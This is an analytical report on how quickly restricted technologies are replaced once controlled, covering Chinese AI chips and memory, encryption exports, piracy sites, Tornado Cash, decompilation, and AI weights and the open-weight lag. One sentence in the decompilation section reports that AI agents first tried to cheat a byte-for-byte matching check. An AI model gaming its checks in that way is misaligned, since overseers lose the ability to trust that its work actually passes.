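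Home-built programmes are also harder to destroy. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the programme ended because Syria had depended on North Korea and could not rebuild. When Israel bombed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to developing centrifuges at home, and nobody outside noticed until inspectors arrived in 1991. Two cases can't prove much, especially as both reactors were imports, but Iraq had people who could try something else and Syria did not.

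### Chinese AI chips since 2019

Centrifuges are a favourable case for home production because the performance a weapons programme needs doesn't rise over time. A basic machine from the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a weapon, so a latecomer doesn't have to match the best modern ones. But an AI developer that wants to keep up with foreign rivals needs chips that improve every year. China's chipmakers could spend as many years as a centrifuge programme takes and still be far behind.

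The United States has restricted their inputs at several levels, from finished chips to the machines that make them.

| What the control restricts | Start | Chinese replacement |
|---|---|---|
| American technology for Huawei | 2019 | Phone processor made by SMIC, September 2023 |
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Before 2021, much wider from October 2022 | SMIC still limited to 7-nanometre production in late 2025 |
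| Advanced AI chips | October 2022 | Huawei's Ascend series; the 950PR entered mass production in March 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | No Chinese manufacturer producing in volume by late November 2026 |

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could not move past the seven-nanometre manufacturing generation because equipment controls denied it the necessary tools, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), December 2025). Smaller numbers mean newer generations, and Nvidia's last seven-nanometre chip was the A100, released in 2020. Huawei is trying to get around the problem by stacking circuits instead of shrinking them. It says its chips will match a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

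SMIC's difficulties at 7 nanometres come partly from limited know-how. Its yields (the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work) are lower than those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer to finished chip, compared with about three at TSMC. Slow production also slows learning, because engineers who must wait for the finished chip to see whether a change worked can try only one or two changes in sequence each year, compared with four at TSMC.

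Some of Huawei's apparent progress came from Taiwanese manufacturing. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, about twice the highest estimate he cites for Huawei's die production in 2025. He suspects that most or even all of the earlier Ascend 910B and 910C chips contained Taiwanese silicon. On Huawei's roadmap, the 950 chips planned for 2026 had less raw computing power than the 910C, which would make sense if Huawei was switching to a less capable manufacturer. The first AI chips that seemed to show a quick recovery may therefore have been another case of buying through third parties.

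### The shortage of memory

By 2026, making processors was no longer Huawei's main problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Under its baseline forecast, Ascend production would need at most 20,000.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips because it didn't have enough HBM. Epoch AI also considers HBM the near-term limit on Huawei's production, even allowing for foreign stockpiles, slower substitutes and smuggled supplies.

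China is doing well in memory chips other than HBM. Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times (*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*) that the memory maker CXMT had started mass production of its fifth-generation platform. But Downing (2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* describes the memory on the 950PR as locally produced, which may be true of small quantities or may just repeat Huawei's label.

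The autumn's news is mixed. In September Huawei brought forward the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. In November it reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM for that chip, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a design whose data connections are twice as dense as those in the Korean firms' current products. Huawei still has to get someone to manufacture the memory in quantity, which is harder than designing it, as SMIC's yields show.

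The shortage has raised prices for customers. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reported in September that Chinese AI chipmakers had raised prices by up to 50% within two months. The controls account for only part of the increase, because memory had become more expensive worldwide. Electricity is another remaining cost. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system, which draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so the extra power use is less of a problem there than it would be in most countries.

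### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In a deliberately generous case, McGuire forecast that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That case assumes Huawei makes twice as many chips as in his median case. The median shares in the table are half of these, which fits his own rounded figures of under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027.

| Year | Generous case | Median case | Other evidence |
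|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% (800,000 chips) | About 2.5% (400,000) | Estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 chips, or roughly 1.3–2.5% |
| 2026 | 4% (2 million) | About 2% (1 million) | Epoch AI: less than 4%; Huawei's target for the 950PR: about 750,000 chips |
| 2027 | 2% (4 million) | About 1% (2 million) | None yet |

The forecast has held up so far, though Huawei's real share in 2025 was probably at most half the 5% forecast. If Huawei meets its 950PR target and makes few other chips, its share for 2026 will be about 1.5% on McGuire's assumptions. The 2027 figure is harder to judge. Releasing the 960DT earlier would raise it, but only if Huawei has memory for the chips.

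McGuire was less accurate about the timing of individual chips. He wrote that Huawei would need two years to offer anything more powerful than Nvidia's H200, because its roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. If the new date holds, Huawei will have taken just over a year.

All of these numbers are less certain than they look. Huawei doesn't publish its output, and Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts, so Epoch's agreement with McGuire is not a fully independent check. Like Epoch, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents from peak specifications, which overstate the performance of Chinese chips. The 910C's peak specifications come close to the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the chip performed only 60% as well.

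To estimate how much of its lost supply China has replaced, it is more useful to compare Huawei's output with China's former purchases from Nvidia than with Nvidia's worldwide output. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese buyers had kept taking at least a fifth of Nvidia's computing power, Huawei's production in 2026 would replace less than a fifth of what they would have bought, and more likely under a tenth. This estimate is crude, because revenue doesn't directly measure computing power and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. But even if it is off by a factor of two, domestic production is still far from replacing the lost supply four years after the chip controls began.

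### Do controls create competitors?

Brookings argues that the controls lost American companies the Chinese market and achieved little. Chinese firms bought $12–15 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2024, when they were allowed to. After Washington's reversals on the H20, Beijing concluded that American supply was unreliable and told companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei now expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up by at least 60%. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market that year.

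Market share can mislead here, because a domestic company's share rises automatically when the leading foreign one disappears, even if buyers end up with far fewer chips. Whether the controls sped up replacement depends on what China would have done without them, and there is good reason to think it would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. The state set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before the United States cut off Huawei. The third, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), according to *Intelligence Portal*, an anonymous tracker of the industry. China has also shut out foreign suppliers when no foreign export control provoked it. In the early 2000s, according to Brookings, it refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments and accepted worse service while its own network, UnionPay, caught up.

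The controls probably helped Chinese manufacturers most by giving them customers, which willingness to spend doesn't do. Huawei had little reason to buy from SMIC while it could use TSMC. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC gave SMIC a large and demanding customer, and blocking Nvidia's chips gave Huawei buyers who would have preferred Nvidia.

The controls on equipment and memory hold Chinese chipmakers back, because they take away tools and materials rather than a competitor. Without any of the controls, Huawei could have had TSMC make its designs openly and fitted the chips with Korean memory. It might well be a stronger rival to Nvidia today, though SMIC would be weaker. So the complaint that controls create competitors is most convincing for finished chips and much less so for the inputs to making them. The evidence isn't enough to quantify either effect.

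After refusing the H20, China was offered a better chip, the H200, but had not bought any H200s by mid-May 2026. Part of its shortage of computing power is therefore now its own choice. McGuire's explanation that China was refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get something better now looks less plausible. He estimated that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in one year than its factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029.

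This makes home production hard to reverse, mainly for political reasons. Washington can withdraw a control quickly, but Beijing now has an industry to protect, and that industry grows every year that SMIC expands. Not all Chinese companies prefer domestic chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it, so some of them might return to Nvidia if Beijing let them. Others are designing their own chips.

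## How fast restricted software and digital files are replaced

Some controls on software have failed at once, but others held for years, even though software, unlike chips, doesn't need a factory. How long a control holds depends mostly on what the adversary has to replace.

Once someone has leaked or released a file, others can copy it in minutes. Rewriting a program from public knowledge takes a skilled person months or years, although AI has begun to cut that time sharply. Replacing a maintained platform takes longest, because its customers also rely on updates, technical support, services the supplier hosts, and other users.

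### Encryption exports in the 1990s

The United States tried for decades to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Before 1996, it restricted exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Users put it on the internet, and copies reached other countries almost immediately. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next major version, which was released from outside the United States in September 1992. A criminal investigation of Zimmermann ended without charges in January 1996, and even a conviction could not have recalled any copies.

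Rewriting took a little longer. By 1995 websites were starting to protect their traffic with SSL, a protocol from the browser maker Netscape. That April the Australian programmer Eric Young wanted "a mindless programming project" (*SSLeay*, 1995), and a friend, Tim Hudson, suggested writing a free version of SSL. By August Young (1995) had announced that the resulting library, SSLeay, could exchange encrypted data with Netscape's own programs. Young had done nearly all the work outside office hours.

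Four months was enough because most of the pieces were public. Young had written code for one of the ciphers years earlier and could find specifications for others. The exception was RC4, a trade secret of the American company RSA, so he relied on a leak of what looked like its code, which somebody had just posted to an internet newsgroup. Australian law also helped, because it controlled exports of encryption on disks but not over the internet.

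SSLeay was soon widely used on secure web servers, according to OpenSSL (2018), the project that took over the code in December 1998. American companies were now moving their own development abroad to get around the export limits. Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach* reports that RSA opened an Australian branch for this reason and hired Young and Hudson.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. They also found that development was spreading to more countries and growing quickly in products for email and private networks. But a count of products doesn't show how many people used them, and most web users worldwide browsed with American software.

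The US government loosened its controls on encryption exports in steps. In late 1996 it allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer submitted a plan for adding key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain the keys. On 14 January 2000 it relaxed the rules much further. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report exports afterwards. The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

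### What the encryption controls still achieved

Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and the export versions of American browsers came with 40-bit keys. A foreign bank could install SSLeay on its server, but a customer with an export browser still got a 40-bit connection, because both ends have to support the longer key.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the correct one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, so the same computers would have needed about 26 years.

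For more than four years after SSLeay worked, an intelligence agency could easily read much ordinary web traffic outside the United States. The control had failed against careful adversaries, who could use PGP, but it still worked against people who never changed their settings. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence this produced.

The policy also weakened security after it ended. Many servers kept the old export modes so that they would still work with old browsers. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern connections to use those modes, which put Americans at risk as well.

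### Closing and blocking websites

When the authorities can't recall copies of a file, they can still shut down the sites where people find them. In June 2011 they closed kino.to, a major German site for unlicensed films. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries before and after the closure. They found that users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites.

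According to an earlier version of the study, *Online copyright enforcement, consumer behavior and market structure*, the site's users cut their piracy by about 30% over the first four weeks but increased their use of licensed sites by only 2.5%. New sites appeared quickly, and the market became more fragmented, so closing any one site in future would remove less of it.

Blocking many pirate sites at once reduced piracy more than blocking one. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the 2013 and 2014 blocks both reduced piracy among affected users, and that the 2014 block increased their use of legal subscription sites by 7–12%. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone had little effect on total piracy or legal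 viewing, which Danaher and colleagues attributed to users switching to other pirate sites.

A likely reason is that searching takes effort. People who lose one site can switch to another they already know, but if every familiar site is gone, they have to find new ones and decide which are safe. Danaher and colleagues disclose that their research programme receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which has an obvious interest in the result, though they say it had no control over the work.

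### Seizing attack-for-hire services

Police have also tried removing many sites at once from a market with no legal alternative. Booters are websites that charge customers, often a few dollars a month, to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. On 14 December 2022 American authorities seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. They seized 13 more addresses on 5 May 2023.

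*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed both operations. After the first, 25 of the 48 booters returned, typically within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned, typically within 42 hours. Police had already seized nine of the 11 once, and the operators of those nine had learned from the experience. The median operator had a new site running an hour after registering its address.

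Vu and colleagues measured the attacks themselves by combining four sources, including decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them. They analysed the weekly counts as interrupted time series. The table covers the first operation.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
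| Customers of the security company Netscout (the type of attack that booters commonly use) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Booters' own published counts | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

Vu and colleagues put the overall fall in attacks at 20–40%, and attacks recovered within about six weeks. Even if the fall had lasted the full six weeks, the operation would have prevented at most about two and a half weeks' worth of attacks. The effect may be smaller, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The second operation had no clear effect.

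The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, but attack volume recovered without them. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both operations. New small booters also opened, much as Mexican producers had replaced American methamphetamine laboratories.

The contrast with the British film blocks suggests that removing many sites is not enough when users have no legal alternative. Film viewers can pay for a streaming service, but there is no legal way to knock a rival off an online game.

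Discouraging customers may be cheaper. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier campaign in which the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

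### Sanctions on software that nobody can remove

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that hide where money came from. They run on public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Users deposit a fixed amount into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a given withdrawal to its owner.

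On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, saying that it had helped launder more than $7 billion. The developers had made its programs impossible to change or delete, so the code kept running and nobody had to copy or rewrite it, but people used it much less. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of about 72%. Activity stayed low until the paper's data ended in December 2023.

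Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, report an even larger drop, of over 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. That figure probably overstates the change on Ethereum. They give an earlier average there of more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would mean over 500,000 deposits between January 2020 and the sanctions. But they count only about 202,000 up to June 2025, so the 3,800 must describe an unusually busy period.

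The two teams also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and did not recover. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools gradually refilled after an initial rush to withdraw, and that only the largest held less on average than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues' own counts support Brownworth and colleagues' account. Deposits minus withdrawals across the pools came to about 148,000 ether in June 2025, around a quarter below the earlier high point of somewhat more than 200,000. A patient user could therefore still hide money there, though with fewer active users to hide among.

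Tornado Cash lost users because most of them had depended on more than its code. Its main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions connected with it. A block builder, usually a company, also has to include each transaction in the ledger. Tornado Cash was designed to have no chokepoint, but it came close to acquiring one after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Some large builders stopped including its transactions, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them.

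The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and Cristodaro and colleagues saw almost no rebound in use by June. That was only three months later, and one of the developers was still awaiting trial, which gave users reason to stay away. The sanctions may also have reduced money laundering much less than they reduced the use of Tornado Cash. Neither team tracked money that moved to other services, and a legal warning probably deters launderers less than it deters other users.

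### What a few weeks' delay is worth to game publishers

Computer game publishers expect their copy protection to fail. Many build Denuvo, a program that blocks unlicensed copies, into their games. Once somebody breaks the protection on a game, anyone can get an unlicensed copy in about the time it takes to download.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games released with Denuvo copy protection between 2014 and 2022. Crackers took an unpredictable amount of time to break the protection, which let Volckmann compare the sales of games that lost it early with those that kept it. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost publishers 20% of their revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost 5%. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that a crack made practically no difference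 by week 12, because most sales had already happened.

If a game would earn €10 million without piracy, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher €2 million, and a crack after six weeks would cost €500,000. Delaying the crack from the first week until after the sixth would therefore save the publisher €1.5 million.

Volckmann estimated these figures from player counts and user reviews because publishers don't release weekly sales. The comparison would also be misleading if crackers worked harder on games they expected to be popular. Still, a control that takes six weeks to get around can prevent most of the harm if most of it would have come in those six weeks.

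### How long Huawei took to replace Google

In May 2019 the US government barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. Google could no longer provide its app store, Maps or YouTube for new Huawei phones, or background services that many other companies' apps need to work. Huawei kept using Android's core code without interruption because it is open source.

The ban also cut Huawei off from other American software, including the systems it used to run its business and design its chips. Huawei's announcements indicate roughly how long it took to replace this software.

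| What Huawei needed | Its replacement | Time since May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Android's core code | The same code, from the open-source release | None |
| A phone operating system under its own name | HarmonyOS 2, June 2021, which still ran Android apps | 25 months |
| Chip-design software | Tools for 14-nanometre and older chips, announced March 2023 | 46 months |
| Business-management software | MetaERP, April 2023 | 47 months |
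| A phone system that no longer depended on Android | HarmonyOS Next, October 2024 | 65 months |

Huawei could afford thousands of engineers, so a lack of programmers doesn't explain why the last step took over five years. It also had to persuade other companies to write apps for a system with few users, and persuade people to use it before many apps were available. When HarmonyOS Next came out, Huawei counted about 15,000 apps and services for it, while Google's store had well over a million.

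The loss of Google hurt Huawei much more abroad than at home. China already blocked most Google services, so Chinese customers noticed little, and HarmonyOS overtook Apple's iOS in China in early 2024. In other countries, Huawei's phone sales fell by 40% within about a month of the ban, as its founder, Ren Zhengfei, confirmed in June 2019. The phones then on sale still had Google's services, but buyers were apparently worried about losing updates later, a problem that copying the existing software could not have solved.

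Later sales figures can't isolate the effect of losing Google, because the United States cut off most of Huawei's advanced chips in 2020.

### The brief limits on chip-design software

Engineers use specialised software to arrange and check the billions of parts in a modern chip. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have most of the Chinese market for this software. In late May 2025 the US government told them they needed licences to sell it there. It withdrew the requirement five to six weeks later, at the start of July, as part of a trade deal with China.

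Chinese designers could keep using software they had already installed, but they risked losing support and updates. An old copy gradually becomes less useful because each new manufacturing process has its own rules about what a factory can produce. The software needs current data about those rules to check a chip before anyone spends millions of dollars making it.

Designing an advanced chip takes a year or more, so a gap of a few weeks could have delayed few projects. The limits also ended too soon for anyone to measure a recovery time. Huawei's experience is a better guide to how long recovery takes. Huawei had strong reasons to hurry, but it took nearly four years after losing access to announce tools for a generation of chips that other companies had been making since about 2014.

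### How AI has shortened rewriting

A game publisher sells the finished program but keeps the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. Hobbyists recover it by decompilation, working backwards from the finished program. The strictest form is matching decompilation, in which the rebuilt code must produce a file identical to the original, byte for byte. This used to take a group of volunteers years for a moderately sized game.

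A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows when the pace changed for one game, *Snowboard Kids 2*. Between 3 September and 17 November 2025, the matched share of the game's code rose from 20% to 25%. The developer doing the matching then let an AI agent work through the functions unattended, and by 2 December the share was 45%. That was about 20 times the earlier pace, but the agent did the easiest functions first, so progress was bound to slow.

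The developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents for three months to reconstruct *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a large commercial game released in 2009. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that by October 2026 the reconstruction contained 99% of the game's functions, and that 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann estimated that the work cost about €1,200 with AI subscriptions and would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

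Requiring an exact match gives an agent a test it can run thousands of times without human help. After a month, Heumann's code ran but did some things wrong, so he added a byte-for-byte check, which the agents first tried to cheat. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the autumn's successes to this kind of automatic test, better tools and earlier human work. Volunteers had spent five or six years on many of the games in the headlines, and AI mostly finished the last part, so three months is not the typical time from start to finish.

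The models are also improving quickly. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests how well models understand compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Decompilation has become so easy that it has damaged the community that used to do it. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing, and its administrator complained that people were using AI to finish volunteers' projects without contributing anything back (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The site has removed its public index and accepts no new projects, but it still tracks the existing ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the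 Community*).

Keeping source code secret therefore protects a program much less than it did a year or two ago, at least once customers have the finished file. Software that runs only on the supplier's computers is harder to rebuild this way because outsiders have no file to match, but they can still imitate what it does. Koebler describes mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office. Mike Nolan, who studies open-source software, told Koebler that he hears from engineers that selling software as a subscription service "is dying as a business model".

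That claim seems too strong for platforms. AI would probably have shortened the part of Huawei's five years spent writing an operating system and adapting apps to it, and it could help a small team maintain a clone. But it can't supply a factory's confidential manufacturing data, and working code doesn't guarantee users. Tornado Cash lost most of its users while its code was free, complete and still running.

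## Which parts of an AI system can be copied, and how quickly

The files in an AI system can be copied, unlike the services and machines it also depends on. A developer uses training methods, code libraries and data to produce a model's weights. Most customers use the finished model through hosted access, sending requests over the internet to the provider's computers. Training and running a model both need computing hardware.

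Methods, code, data and weights are information and can be copied, but one of them alone is seldom enough to replace a working system. Someone who downloads the weights still needs chips to run them, and someone who learns a training method still has to train a model.

### Training methods and code

Companies restrict access to their training methods mainly by keeping them secret. Governments can do little to restrict a method once it is public, and US export rules generally exempt published research.

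On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It did not publish the details or the model's full reasoning, but competitors released similar models within months.

| Reasoning model | Time since o1-preview | What it achieved |
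|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal version | About 2 weeks | Reproduced the method, according to hearsay |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Reached several of the same benchmark scores |
| Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | Closed the gap on a combined score |

The two-week figure comes from a footnote in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which presents it as word of mouth. DeepSeek has two dates because researchers disagree about what counts as catching up. *How far behind are open models* analyzes 17 benchmarks and counts a rival as caught up when it first reaches a score that the leader has reached. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, average several benchmarks, and by that measure the first R1 was still 12 points behind.

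Both figures probably understate how long the work took, because much of the idea was public before the launch. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding correct steps in a solution and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that plan ahead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing related research by mid-2024. Competitors were therefore already working on the problem when o1-preview showed that it could be solved. Just knowing that something works can speed up rivals, because they can commit people and chips to it with less risk.

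Staff movement is harder to trace. Epoch AI notes that researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but it gives no case of a move spreading the reasoning method. It also doesn't try to estimate how much publication, staff movement and independent discovery each contributed to the method's spread within a few months.

The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 offers a cleaner test of how much full publication helps others copy a system. Google DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but described the design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the computing power to train. The academics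 therefore achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the full details, although those details may account for much of the ten-point gap.

Publication helps latecomers catch up. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper on how it trained the model. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that some Chinese labs began building their own large models only after DeepSeek's success. Many needed just six months to come close to the best open-weight models.

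Even a rival that immediately understands a method has to pay for experiments and a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying gave them all the information they needed.

A rival that is willing to wait needs less computing power than the leader did to build a similar model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about 11 times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot had almost matched GPT-5 within six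 months, but OpenAI had already released a better model by then.

Code libraries can be copied without a comparable delay. Developers publish the main ones, such as PyTorch, which most AI researchers use to build and train models, so anyone can download them in minutes. A government that tried to restrict them now would face the same problem as the officials who tried to recall encryption software. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, is harder to replicate, as Google's phone services are, because Nvidia keeps important parts closed and a competitor has to replace the tools and persuade programmers to switch.

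### How weights spread

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers it approved. A week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get the copies back. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version.

Model weights are still easy to copy, although the files have grown. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.1 terabytes and takes about two and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model costs far more than downloading it, because the weights alone nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips.

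A developer can restrict access to a model's weights by guarding the computers that hold them. In January 2025 the US government also issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models, but exempted open-weight models. It abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Weights spread today mainly because other developers train models nearly as good as the best closed ones and publish them, rather than through leaks or theft. Someone who can't get the best closed model can wait for an open-weight equivalent, and the length of that wait is called the open-weight lag.

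Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that open-weight models are generally about three months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have run their own tests.

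| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
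| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Part of the difference comes from when the lag was measured, because it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

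Barry's cybersecurity estimate includes a longer wait of this kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so it was released at most about five and a half months after GPT-5.4 and four months after GPT-5.5.

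Raschka's general measure would also have given a longer lag in October. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, which Moonshot had planned for the end of July. If no better open-weight model had appeared by mid-October, the lag would have grown to more than five and a half months. The difference between a general lag of three months and a cybersecurity lag of six to seven is therefore weak evidence that cyber abilities spread more slowly. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite.

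The measured lag also depends on the test. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks or accidentally include the questions in the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. That may be why *How far behind are open models* found a lag almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. But private testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The lag may be longer in real work than on either kind of test. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but prefer Fable for their own work.

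Open models also seem to take longer to match closed models on long tasks. AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

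Most of these estimates count from a closed model's public release, although its developer has usually had the model for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. If an adversary could steal weights from inside the company, an estimate based on release dates would overstate how long the control lasts.

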